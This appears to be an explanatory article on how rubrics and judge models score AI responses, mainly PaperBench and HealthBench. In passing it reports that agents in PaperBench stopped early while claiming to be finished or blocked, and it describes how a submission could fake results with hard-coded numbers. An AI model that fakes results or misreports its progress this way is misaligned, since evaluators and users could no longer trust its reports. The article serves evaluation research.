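# Rubric-based evaluation of AI model responses

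## What a rubric is and how it produces a score

A rubric is a written set of criteria for judging a piece of work, with a rule for turning the verdicts on those criteria into a score. Teachers have long marked essays this way. AI researchers now use rubrics to evaluate language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, on tasks that have no single right answer, such as advising a patient, writing a financial memo, or cleaning up code. A person sometimes does the grading, but more often it is done by a second language model, which researchers call the judge.

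Older tests mostly avoid the need for a judge. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that appeared at leading conferences up to 2024. Of these, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact match, where a program compares the answer with a stored key, and only 17.1% used a language model as a judge at all. Exact match works for answers like "42" or "option C", but not for an explanation of why a mail system sometimes delivers replies to the wrong person. Two correct explanations may have hardly a phrase in common, and a wrong one may share most of its wording with the key.

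A grader can give any text one overall rating, such as 7 out of 10. But an accurate answer that rambles and an elegant one with a dangerous mistake could both get a 7, so a developer can't tell from the number what to fix. Many evaluators instead show a grader two responses and ask which is better. This pairwise preference ranks the responses, but it doesn't record the reason for the choice or whether either response is good.

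### From classroom marking to yes/no criteria

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, traces the idea to educational measurement and cites the education researcher Susan Brookhart. Brookhart defines a rubric as a set of criteria with a description, for each criterion, of the work at each level of quality. By this definition, a list of yes/no questions is a checklist and not a rubric, though AI researchers mostly ignore the distinction.

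Rubrics come in three levels of detail, a classification Chen and colleagues also adapt from education. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgment, so Chen and colleagues treat it as a forerunner of rubrics proper. An analytic rubric scores each dimension separately, such as 4 out of 5 for accuracy and 3 out of 5 for clarity. An atomic rubric consists of minimal yes/no statements, such as "advises the user to call emergency services", so the grader decides only whether something is present, not how good it is.

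*FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023), an influential analytic design, divided the quality of a response into four abilities (logical thinking, background knowledge, problem handling and user alignment) and those into twelve skills, including factuality, completeness and conciseness. For each of 1,740 instructions, a language model picked the three skills that mattered most, and a grader then scored the response from 1 to 5 on each. Every score had a description. On logical correctness, for example, a 3 meant inaccuracies that take considerable effort to correct, and a 4 meant minor errors that are easy to fix.

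Ye and colleagues then compared scores from GPT-4, the strongest judge they tried, with human scores on 200 instructions. Skill-by-skill scoring gave a rank correlation of 0.680, against 0.641 for a single overall score and 0.333 for a program that counts overlapping words. Removing the level descriptions lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.646, while removing the reference answer lowered it much more, to 0.516.

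The human graders drifted towards the middle scores, a known weakness of five-point scales. For the 89 hardest instructions, Ye and colleagues switched to instance-specific rubrics, each consisting of up to five sub-questions written for a single prompt. Many later benchmarks kept the specific questions but replaced the scale with yes-or-no answers.

The evidence suggests that yes/no judgments are more reliable than finer-grained ones, with some caveats. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), the open model Qwen 2.5-72B graded students' science answers. It matched the expert labels 76% of the time when choosing between correct and incorrect, but 57% of the time when choosing among five labels. Agreement fell partly because five labels leave more ways to miss. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (the formula is given below), also fell, from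 0.51 to 0.34. The five labels were categories such as "contradictory" and "irrelevant" rather than points on a scale, so the result applies only indirectly to five-point ratings.

In *Autorubric*, which describes a software framework for rubric grading, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested a judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. The judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on a yes/no criterion for factual accuracy, and between 38% and 58% of the time on four graded criteria such as helpfulness. On the graded criteria, however, it was within one step of the reference in 85% to 93% of cases. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against using these results to rank types of criteria, since their set contained only one yes/no criterion.

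Yes/no criteria seem to make verdicts repeatable but lose gradation. A response that almost meets a criterion gets a zero, the same as a blank response. Rubric writers recover some of the detail by writing more criteria, which is one reason modern rubrics have ten or twenty per task.

### Three meanings of "hierarchical"

Researchers use the term "hierarchical rubric" to mean quite different things, and a response's score depends on which meaning applies. Suppose a rubric has eight yes/no criteria, two about accuracy and six about presentation, and a response meets one accuracy criterion and all six presentation criteria.

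Suppose the eight criteria form a flat rubric, a list with no levels between the criteria and the total. With equal weights, the response scores 7/8, or 0.875. If each criterion also has a group label, an evaluator can calculate subscores, here 0.5 for accuracy and 1.0 for presentation, but the labels don't affect the total.

In a tree rubric they do. Here "accurate" and "well presented" are branches with weights of their own, and the eight criteria are the leaves, the level at which grading happens. Scores add upwards. If a branch has parts with scores $s_i$ and weights $w_i$, its score is

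$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If accuracy has a weight of 3 and presentation a weight of 1, the same response scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.0) / 4 = 0.625. An accuracy leaf now changes the total by 0.375 and a presentation leaf by about 0.04. This nine-to-one ratio isn't written in the rubric, but follows from the weights and the number of leaves in each branch. PaperBench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce research papers, uses a large tree of this kind.

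The word can also mean an order of priority, in which some criteria override others. Failing a critical criterion sets the whole branch above it to zero. If the missed accuracy criterion is critical, the accuracy branch drops from 0.5 to 0 and the total to 0.25. The same response with the same verdicts can therefore score 0.875 or 0.25, depending on how the rubric combines them.

Real rubrics mix these devices. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses flat lists with both group labels and priorities. In its test-writing tasks, criteria labelled "test comprehensiveness" are must-haves, and missing any of them fails the task. Criteria about where the tests sit in the codebase, or whether they follow local conventions, add detail to the analysis but don't affect whether an attempt passes.

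### From criteria to a reported score

Writing the criteria is the expensive part of making a rubric. For SWE Atlas, professional software engineers wrote the tasks, the rubrics and a reference solution that passes every check. A separate quality team reviewed their work. Three more experts then audited each task, and Raghavendra and colleagues removed any criterion that at least two of the three had marked as invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. The final rubrics average 10.5 criteria for a question about a codebase and about 17 for a test-writing or refactoring task (refactoring means restructuring code without changing its behaviour). A cheaper method is to have a language model draft the criteria, as was done for the hardest FLASK items, where researchers then pruned the model's sub-questions.

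The rubric's writers can then give each criterion a weight. In ResearcherBench, a set of 65 research questions that Rao and Callison-Burch used to try out their software, weights range from 1 for a nice-to-have to 3 for a core finding. Weights can also be negative, to penalize things a response should not do.

The judge then grades the response, either with one criterion per call (isolated grading) or with the whole list at once (joint grading). Autorubric uses isolated grading, so three judges and ten criteria require thirty calls for each response. Each judge must briefly explain every verdict and may answer that it cannot assess a criterion. The SWE Atlas judge is deliberately instructed to decide only whether the described behaviour is present, not whether it is desirable. If it answers "yes" to a criterion such as "introduces unsafe code", ordinary software outside the judge converts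 that answer to a fail.

That software also does the aggregation, the step that combines verdicts into scores. With a verdict $v_i$ of 1 for met and 0 for unmet, the usual Autorubric formula is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}$$

and anything below 0 or above 1 gets cut back to that range. A response that meets criteria worth 3 and 2, misses one worth 1 and triggers a penalty of 2 scores (3 + 2 − 2) / 6 = 0.5.

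Many recent benchmarks use a stricter rule, which counts a task only if the response meets every criterion. *GDP.pdf* (2026), a benchmark of professional questions about long documents, defines both a mean rubric score and a strict pass rate on the same verdicts, and ranks models by the strict one. Under the strict rule, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all fail the SWE Atlas task about the misdirected mail mentioned earlier, although each did part of it. The reference answer contains three observations from the running program. GPT-5.4 produced two of them precisely but never set up the third case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got a rubric score of 0.67, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which only read the code, got 0.33.

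A rubric produces subscores, and whoever publishes the results decides how much of this detail to report. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed define what they measure as a composite of several abilities, and they advise measuring the components separately. Subscores make that easy, and together they show a model's strengths and weaknesses.

Rubric grading now contributes to the rankings people use to compare models. The Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, three of them involve rubrics in version 5 and together make up 35% of the index: AA-Briefcase (office projects, 15%), FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software, 15%) and GDP.pdf (5%). Two of these also use older methods, with pairwise comparisons in AA-Briefcase and software tests in FrontierCode.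 When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched this version in October 2026, the best model scored 46% on FrontierCode, where failing any blocking check means zero, and 33% on GDP.pdf.

Those numbers look low for models this capable, partly because under the strict rule a model can meet most of the criteria and still fail most tasks. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), a sister benchmark on spreadsheets, has 791 criteria for 70 tasks, or about eleven each. Its top model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed on 38.3% of attempts. A model that met 92% of criteria, with its misses scattered at random, would pass only about 40% of eleven-criterion tasks (0.92¹¹ ≈ 0.40). Misses probably cluster on hard tasks, so the true share of criteria met could be lower than 92%.

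### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if another grader, or the same grader on another run, would give the same verdict. It is valid if it measures what it is claimed to measure. Bean and colleagues use the term construct validity for how well a benchmark score supports a claim about the ability behind it. A reliable score can still be invalid, as when a bathroom scale always reads five kilos heavy, or when a scale accurate to the gram is used to measure intelligence.

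Raghavendra and colleagues measured the reliability of grading in several ways. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 responses five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the criteria, with an average kappa of 0.983 between runs. When three models judged the same responses, kappa between pairs ranged from 0.739 to 0.837. On a sample of 200 verdicts, kappa between Opus 4.5 and human graders was 0.88.

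The 0.983 is the least informative of these figures. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, points out that agreement across repeated runs of one prompt captures only the randomness in how the model generates text. A judge that misreads a criterion the same way every time will agree with itself perfectly. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade 210 short science answers built so that the correct verdict on every checklist item was known. On the answers with usable output, the judge got 4.72% of verdicts wrong, nearly always by accepting items that were absent. It accepted 10.4% of absent items and rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

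Zhu also computed a standard reliability coefficient from educational testing that doesn't require correct answers. It was 0.5223, which looks alarmingly low, but it was 0.5231 when computed on the error-free verdicts. The low value mostly reflected how much the test answers varied rather than errors by the judge.

The choice of judge can substantially change a system's overall score. On ResearcherBench, Rao and Callison-Burch gave two judges the same answers and criteria. OpenAI's research agent scored 0.62 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge and 0.77 with Gemini 3 Flash. Both judges ranked the three systems in the same order, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant with only one judge. Rankings seem to depend less on the judge than absolute scores do, but the judge can still affect the ranking when two systems are close.

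Validity is harder to quantify. In SWE Atlas (Raghavendra et al.), every model would have passed 60% to 80% of the time if refactoring had been scored only by running the software's tests. Pass rates on the must-have criteria were roughly 15 to 40 points lower, because agents left duplicated code and obsolete definitions behind. The tests measured only whether the program still worked, so the rubric is better evidence about engineering quality, provided its criteria are the ones that good engineers care about.

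### Measuring agreement between graders

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of verdicts on which two graders coincide. It flatters graders whenever one verdict is much commoner than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement that chance alone would produce,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than luck.

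Suppose two graders check the same 100 criteria and each passes 80. Both pass 70, both fail 10, and they disagree on the other 20, so their agreement is 80%. If each grader instead passed criteria at random at the same rate, both would pass a criterion 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Chance alone would therefore produce 68% agreement, which is most of the observed 80%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

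Kappa treats the two graders as equals. When one of them is the reference, usually a human expert, two other statistics are common. For either verdict, precision is the share of the judge's uses of that verdict that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the judge finds. F1 combines them, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so that the rarer verdict counts as much as the commoner one:

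$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}, \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{F_1^{\text{met}} + F_1^{\text{not met}}}{2}$$

Balanced accuracy leaves precision out and averages the two recalls:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{recall}^{\text{met}} + \text{recall}^{\text{not met}}}{2}$$

The table below applies all four statistics to the 100 criteria in the example, with one grader as the reference. It also includes a judge that passes every criterion.

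| Statistic | Second grader | Judge that passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Unlike raw agreement, the other three measures can distinguish a grader who read the work from one who did not. For Zhu's judge, balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on present items (99.9%) and on absent items (89.6%), or about 95%. If those two rates held on a test where nearly every item was present, balanced accuracy would stay the same, but plain accuracy would rise towards 99.9% and hide the judge's tendency to credit items that are absent.

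Published figures show the same gap between raw agreement and kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59, which implies that chance alone would produce about 51% agreement. The worked example also had 80% raw agreement, but its kappa was only 0.38, since its chance agreement was higher. Because kappa depends on how common each verdict is, comparing kappas between tests with very different pass rates is risky.

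An overall kappa can also hide low agreement on individual criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compares three judges with a human consensus on seven criteria for replies to users who show signs of psychosis. The judges' overall kappas ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but their kappas on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

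## PaperBench: a weighted tree of requirements

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI agents can replicate machine-learning research. It asks them to redo, from scratch, the experiments in 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference. For each paper, the agent gets the text and an addendum with clarifications from the paper's authors. It never sees the rubric and may not look at the authors' code.

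The agent must submit a code repository with a script, reproduce.sh, that runs all the experiments. OpenAI's software copies the repository to a clean machine, runs the script, and passes everything on for grading. The fresh run makes it harder for an agent to pass off hard-coded numbers as experimental results. In early trials, human experts needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt, so Starace and colleagues built a language-model judge, along with rubrics detailed enough for it to use.

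### Writing 8,316 leaves

Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and colleagues reviewed the draft. One of the paper's original authors then checked it, often over several rounds, and settled points the paper had left open. Each rubric took multiple weeks.

Each rubric starts from one broad requirement, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions, and splits it into narrower ones. The writers kept splitting until they thought an expert who knew the paper could check each final requirement, or leaf, in under 15 minutes. In the rubric for one reinforcement-learning paper, a branch runs from the methods to the model architecture, then to one network and its encoder. It ends in a leaf about how the encoder sorts the reward signal into 32 bins, which a grader can check by finding a few lines of code.

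The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total. The smallest has 69, and the largest, for a paper on neural networks that solve differential equations, has 1,963.

The judge grades only the leaves, on the assumption that a submission which meets every requirement under a node has also met the node. If the rubric's writers forgot something important, no check higher up the tree will catch it.

### Code, execution and results

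Each leaf is one of three types. A code-development leaf is met if the source code appears to correctly implement what the leaf describes. An execution leaf is met if running the script carried out a particular step. A result-match leaf is met if the output shows a particular finding from the paper.

One of the 20 papers is about predicting which examples a language model will forget after an update. A code leaf in its rubric requires code that generates a model's predictions on a test set and scores them. An execution leaf requires that the script ran one forecasting method on every model and dataset in a specified table and recorded the scores. A result leaf requires those scores to show that removing one component of the method makes the forecasts worse. The agent doesn't need to match the published numbers exactly, since its instructions allow a reasonable margin of error.

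The judge sees different files for each type:

| Evidence | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | yes | yes | yes |
| Source code | yes | yes | no |
| The script reproduce.sh | yes | yes | yes |
| Log of the run | no | yes | yes |
| Files produced by the run | no | no | yes |
| Number of leaves | 3,674 | 4,076 | 566 |

Result leaves directly test whether a paper has been replicated, but if they were the only leaves, an agent that got nearly everything right and then hit one fatal bug would score zero, the same as an agent that handed in an empty folder. Scores wouldn't show models improving until they were already very good. Code leaves alone wouldn't be enough either, because in practice being certain that code is correct requires running it. Execution leaves cover the stage in between, where the experiment has run but the numbers came out wrong.

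If a submission is missing its entry script, reproduce.sh, it gets zero on every execution and result leaf but keeps its credit for code. PaperBench has no critical criteria of the kind Mind2Web 2 uses, so failing one requirement never cancels points earned on another.

The judge doesn't see the source code when it grades result leaves, so a program that wrote the published numbers to a file during the run could presumably pass some of them, although it should fail the matching code leaves. Starace and colleagues say they can't rule out loopholes in rubrics this large.

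### How much one leaf counts

Each node is weighted by its importance relative to its siblings, not by its difficulty. A leaf scores 1 or 0, and a parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, as described earlier for tree rubrics.

For example, a tree might have two branches. Branch A has weight 3 and three leaves, with weights 2, 1 and 1. The submission passes the first two and fails the last, so A scores (2 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75. Branch B has weight 1 and two equally weighted leaves, one of which passes, so it scores 0.5. The root score is (3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.6875. The unweighted fraction of leaves passed is 3/5, or 0.60.

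To see what a single leaf is worth, follow its path down from the root. At each step, take the node's share of the total weight among its siblings, itself included, and multiply the shares together:

$$W_{\text{leaf}} = \prod_{n \,\in\, \text{path}} \frac{w_n}{\sum_{m \,\in\, \text{siblings}(n)} w_m}$$

These effective weights add up to 1, and the root score is the sum of the effective weights of the passed leaves.

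| Leaf | Share at the branch level | Share within the branch | Effective weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3/4 | 2/4 | 0.3750 | pass |
| A2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.1875 | pass |
| A3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.1875 | fail |
| B1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.1250 | pass |
| B2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.1250 | fail |

A2 and B1 both have a written weight of 1, but A2 counts one and a half times as much. Adding two more leaves of equal weight to branch B would reduce each leaf's share of the total score there from 0.125 to 0.0625, even though the existing written weights stay the same.

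A leaf's share of the score also depends on its depth in the tree. Suppose the writer decides that A1 is too broad and splits it into three narrower leaves. If the leaves go one level down, under A1, each gets a third of A1's weight (0.125), so together they still count for 0.375 and nothing else changes. If the same three leaves go directly under A in place of A1, with a weight of 2 each, they count for 0.1875 each and 0.5625 together, while A2 and A3 drop to about 0.094 each.

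These differences are very large in PaperBench. The headline score is a plain average over the 20 papers, so each paper counts for 5%. An average leaf in the 69-leaf rubric therefore affects the score about 28 times as much as an average leaf in the largest rubric, which has 1,963. That rubric holds almost a quarter of all the leaves in the benchmark, and 1,815 of its leaves are execution leaves.

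The tree keeps this one paper from dominating the results, as it would in a flat count over the whole benchmark. But the figure of 8,316 overstates the amount of independent evidence. A later controlled comparison tested whether judges and humans agree more closely when the rubric is a tree than when it is a list.

### The judge, step by step

The PaperBench judge, SimpleJudge, grades one leaf at a time. For a leaf about code or execution, it starts from the source, configuration and documentation files. For a leaf about results, it starts from the documentation and from data files that the run created or changed. If these files all fit into the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), the judge gets all of them. Otherwise, the model first ranks the files by how relevant they look to the leaf, and the judge gets only the top ten.

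The judge's prompt then contains the paper, the addendum, the selected files, the leaf, and some of the criteria that come before the leaf in the tree. (According to the main text of the PaperBench paper, the judge sees the full rubric, but the appendix mentions only earlier siblings and direct ancestors.) Some papers have a second addendum that only the judge sees.

The judge first describes what a correct solution would look like, then compares the files with that description, and then gives a score of 0 or 1. Its instructions are to be strict, to treat anything missing as a failure, and to ignore anything outside the leaf. A second model, GPT-4o, extracts the score from the judge's answer.

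Grading a submission takes about 50 million input tokens (word fragments) on average, or roughly 120,000 for each leaf of an average-sized rubric.

To test the judge, Starace and colleagues put together partial replications of five papers, some written from scratch and some adapted from the original authors' code. They graded every leaf by hand and compared several models' grades with their own. The table shows F1, averaged over the papers, for three of the models and for random guessing.

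| Judge | All leaves | Code | Execution | Results | Cost per submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | none |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |

PaperBench uses OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini as its standard judge because it graded about as well as the much larger o1 for less than a tenth of the price. Grading by a human expert would cost around $1,200 per submission, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour.

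The judge is weakest on code leaves, where it has to decide whether a program is correct without seeing it run, and agents in 2025 earned almost all their points on those leaves. Five papers is also a small sample. Starace and colleagues don't report how often two human graders agreed, so it's hard to say how far 0.83 is from the best achievable figure.

Random errors affect the total score less than they affect single leaves, because they mostly cancel out over hundreds of leaves, but errors in one direction add up. A judge that tends to credit absent items, as the one in Zhu's experiment did, would inflate the scores of the weakest submissions most, because they are missing the most items.

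### What the leaf types revealed about agents

The 2025 scores are out of date, but the breakdown by leaf type still shows what a tree can help diagnose. All figures are percentages. The standard agent could stop at any time within the 12-hour limit. A modified version made the model work in small steps for the full 12 hours.

| Agent | Overall | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
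| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, standard | 21.0 | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| o1, standard | 13.2 | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| o1, full 12 hours | 24.4 | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| o1, full 36 hours | 26.0 | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Best of three human attempts, three papers | 41.4 | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

The agents could write a lot of plausible code, but they rarely got it to run and produce the right results. Their scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes out of the 12 hours allowed. Most models also stopped early, claiming they had either finished or hit a problem they couldn't solve.

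The overall score doesn't show some of these differences. With the standard agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat o1 by almost eight points, entirely because of its code, while o1 scored about three times as high on execution. An extra day did not improve o1's code score but slightly raised the other two, as the model slowly got more of its experiments to run. A developer who saw only the overall scores, 24.4 without the extra day and 26.0 with it, would mistake this for a small general improvement.

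The human attempts came from people who had or were working towards a machine-learning PhD. After 48 hours of work, they were well ahead of the models on all three types of requirement, but even their best attempts matched only 8.9% of results by weight, so result leaves seem to be hard for both people and models at this time limit.

As a rough guess from the table, code leaves seem to carry about half of the total weight, since o1 scored 24.4% overall with 43.3% on code and almost nothing elsewhere. If so, an agent could approach 50% without getting a single experiment to run. That seems fine if the score is meant to measure progress in programming, but it is too generous if the score is meant to measure how much of a paper was replicated.

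### The code-only variant and newer scores

Because the full test is expensive, Starace and colleagues also released PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips running the submitted code and grades only the code leaves. It needs no graphics processor and cuts the cost of grading from about $66 to $10 per paper. They expected it to also halve the cost of running the agents on all 20 papers, from $8,000 to $4,000.

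The code-only score is only a rough guide to the full score. For o1, the two had a correlation of 0.48, so the code-only score accounts for about 23% of the variation in the full score (0.48² ≈ 0.23). Starace and colleagues recommend the code-only version only as a preliminary, noisy indication.

Researchers use the code-only version anyway, mostly because it costs less. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) tests a way of storing research knowledge for agents on a small subset of that version, and limits the standard agents to one hour per paper.

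The best models now score close to the maximum on this version. In August 2026 Qwen, the Chinese model developer, reported scores of 93.0% for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In 2025 o1 scored 43.4%. Qwen labels the row "PaperBench" and mentions the code-only mode in a footnote, so a reader could mistake 93% for the full-replication score.

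Scores on the full test are much lower. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on all 20 papers, with a 24-hour limit and GPT-5.4 as the judge. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using GPT-5.5, scored 29.45%. The paper's own system, a team of agents that keep shared notes and records in files, scored 33.73% with the open model GLM-5. The same model scored 22.58% in the standard PaperBench agent, so the score depends heavily on the software around the model.

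Part of the gap between 93% and 34% surely comes from leaving out execution and results. But the models, judges and time limits also differed, so we can't tell from the two sets of scores how large that part is. The line that Starace and colleagues fitted to o1's scores (full score = 0.45 × code-only score + 0.05) would predict a full score of about 47% from a code-only score of 93%. This is only a rough guide, because 93% is far outside the range of the data they used, but it suggests that a near-perfect code-only score is compatible with a full score below 50%.

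The average also hides big differences between papers. Codex scored 57.1% on a paper about adapting image models and 1.5% on one about fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. Starace and colleagues had already seen scores on a single paper vary widely between runs, from 14% to 68% in one case, and advise running each agent several times.

OpenAI seems to have moved from PaperBench to other tests. In its December 2025 safety report for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI used a ten-paper subset of PaperBench and called the model its best so far on that subset. PaperBench is not among the tests listed in the reports for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-5.4 Thinking in March.

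### Checking the rubrics against the papers

An agent can deliberately meet a requirement only if it can find out what the requirement is. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared 8,921 PaperBench requirements for 23 papers with the text of those papers. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of the requirements, and 37.3% of those for code development. Missing hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training a model, made up 26.2% of the gaps.

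Liu and colleagues use these numbers to argue for a new, machine-readable format for publishing research, so they have some interest in showing that ordinary papers leave things out. They compared the requirements with the papers alone, but agents also get the addendum. An agent can also satisfy a requirement that isn't fully specified if a competent engineer would make the same choice by default.

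Still, the finding raises a question about validity. Having an author help with the rubric makes it accurate about what the author did, but the author also knows many details that the paper leaves out, and some of them may have become leaves. An agent that makes a different but equally sensible choice could then lose points for not guessing the author's.

In code-only scoring, a model meets 93% of the code requirements by weight, even though the papers spell out only 37% of them. The addenda probably explain some of this gap, and strong models are good at guessing standard choices.

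There are also less flattering explanations. Most of the original code has been online for years, and Starace and colleagues warned in 2025 that later models might learn it in training. The judge may also be lenient. Qwen used Claude Opus 4.6 as its judge, but the published F1 of 0.83 is for o3-mini. Testing Claude Opus 4.6 on the human-graded submissions would help separate these explanations, especially on code leaves, where o3-mini performed worst.

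### Rubric writers and grading costs

PaperBench has only 20 papers largely because few people can write the rubrics. The writer has to understand the paper in depth, and Starace and colleagues found it difficult to train others to the standard they wanted. They also needed help from the original authors, and had to contact 42 to find 20 who agreed. The language models they tried at the time, such as o1, were good at explaining papers but couldn't produce a reliable rubric from start to finish, and checking such a large rubric for mistakes is slow.

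By 2026 some researchers were using model-written rubrics regardless. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes a system that trains agents to reproduce individual figures from papers, with a language model writing the rubric for each task. The model doesn't see the original figure, so that the rubric covers the paper's claims and not details like the range of an axis. The judge is a coding agent that, rather than receiving a fixed selection of files, has ten minutes to look around the submission before it scores each dimension. A model can write far more rubrics than 20 authors could, but no author checks them, so a misunderstanding of the paper can go straight into the grading.

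Grading has become cheaper since 2025, but so have the agents. Chen, Chen and colleagues put the cost of grading all 20 papers at about $832, or $42 each. This was more than the cost of running the agents, which was $12 to $16 per paper for their own and $33 for Codex. They say the cost of grading limits how often anyone can repeat the full evaluation. This is a problem because the benchmark's scores vary so much between runs.

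A cheaper option is to grade fewer, larger pieces. Starace and colleagues tried cutting the tree off at a set depth and merging everything below each cut into one item, which the judge scored anywhere from 0 to 1. Cutting at depth three made grading ten times cheaper, and on the one submission they report, the total score stayed close to the full tree's. They call the result preliminary, and the pruned tree worked badly in other cases.

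## HealthBench: physicians' criteria, their scores and their disagreements

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well language models handle conversations about health. It has 5,000 small rubrics, unlike PaperBench, which has 20 very large ones. Each conversation has its own rubric and ends with a message from the user. The model under test writes the next reply, and a judge checks it against the rubric.

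A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for these rubrics, with a median of 11 per conversation. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models, an automated pipeline generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed. Others came from physicians' attempts to provoke bad answers and from a Google dataset of common health searches. The users include members of the public and health workers.

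Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna et al., 2026), which reused the rubrics to grade Google's search summaries, gives two examples. A response earns 7 points if it states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. About 30% of the criteria in the study carried negative points.

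HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria, which are general enough to apply to many conversations. One requires that the response contain no factually incorrect information. Of the 5,000 conversations, 3,671 have at least one consensus criterion, and these form a subset called HealthBench Consensus. Another subset, HealthBench Hard, has 1,000 conversations that are especially difficult for models.

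### Points, penalties and scores below zero

HealthBench adds up points in the same way as Autorubric. A response's score is the sum of the points for every criterion it meets, including the negative ones, divided by the sum of all the rubric's positive points, as Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) explain in *JHealthBench-L*, their Japanese adaptation of the benchmark. A response meets a negative criterion when it does the bad thing the criterion describes. The table shows a made-up rubric about a medicine.

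| Criterion | Label | Points | Verdict | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct dose | accuracy | +10 | met | 10 |
| Lists the symptoms that need urgent care | completeness | +5 | not met | 0 |
| Avoids jargon | communication quality | +3 | met | 3 |
| Claims the medicine is safe with alcohol | accuracy | −6 | met | −6 |

The response earns 7 of 18 points, or 39%. Without the claim about alcohol it would have earned 13, or 72%, so this one mistake lowers the score by 33 percentage points. In a longer rubric with 60 positive points, the same mistake would lower it by only 10. A penalty's effect on the score therefore depends partly on how many good things the physician listed.

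Penalties can push a response's score below zero, as an example in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) shows. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia is bleeding into a joint and that the blood pressure keeps falling despite treatment. The rubric gives 10 points for a call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The response mentioned fluids but included no call for help and no specific dose, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of 25 points, or −12%.

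Two criteria cover the call for help, so leaving it out lowered the score by 20 points, twice the official maximum for one criterion. The rubric's writers can pair criteria this way to give an urgent requirement extra weight in a flat list, but they can also double-count something by accident.

HealthBench keeps negative scores when averaging over conversations and clips only the final average to the range from 0 to 1. Ravichandran and colleagues print a formula that clips each response's score instead. If two conversations score −0.12 and 0.50, the average is 0.19 under the first rule and 0.25 under the second. On the Hard subset, they compare a score of 0.68 for their own company's medical assistant with a published 0.46 for GPT-5. If they used this formula, part of their assistant's lead comes from the different clipping rule.

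Like PaperBench, HealthBench has no critical criteria, so a response can make up the points it loses for a missing warning by meeting several minor criteria.

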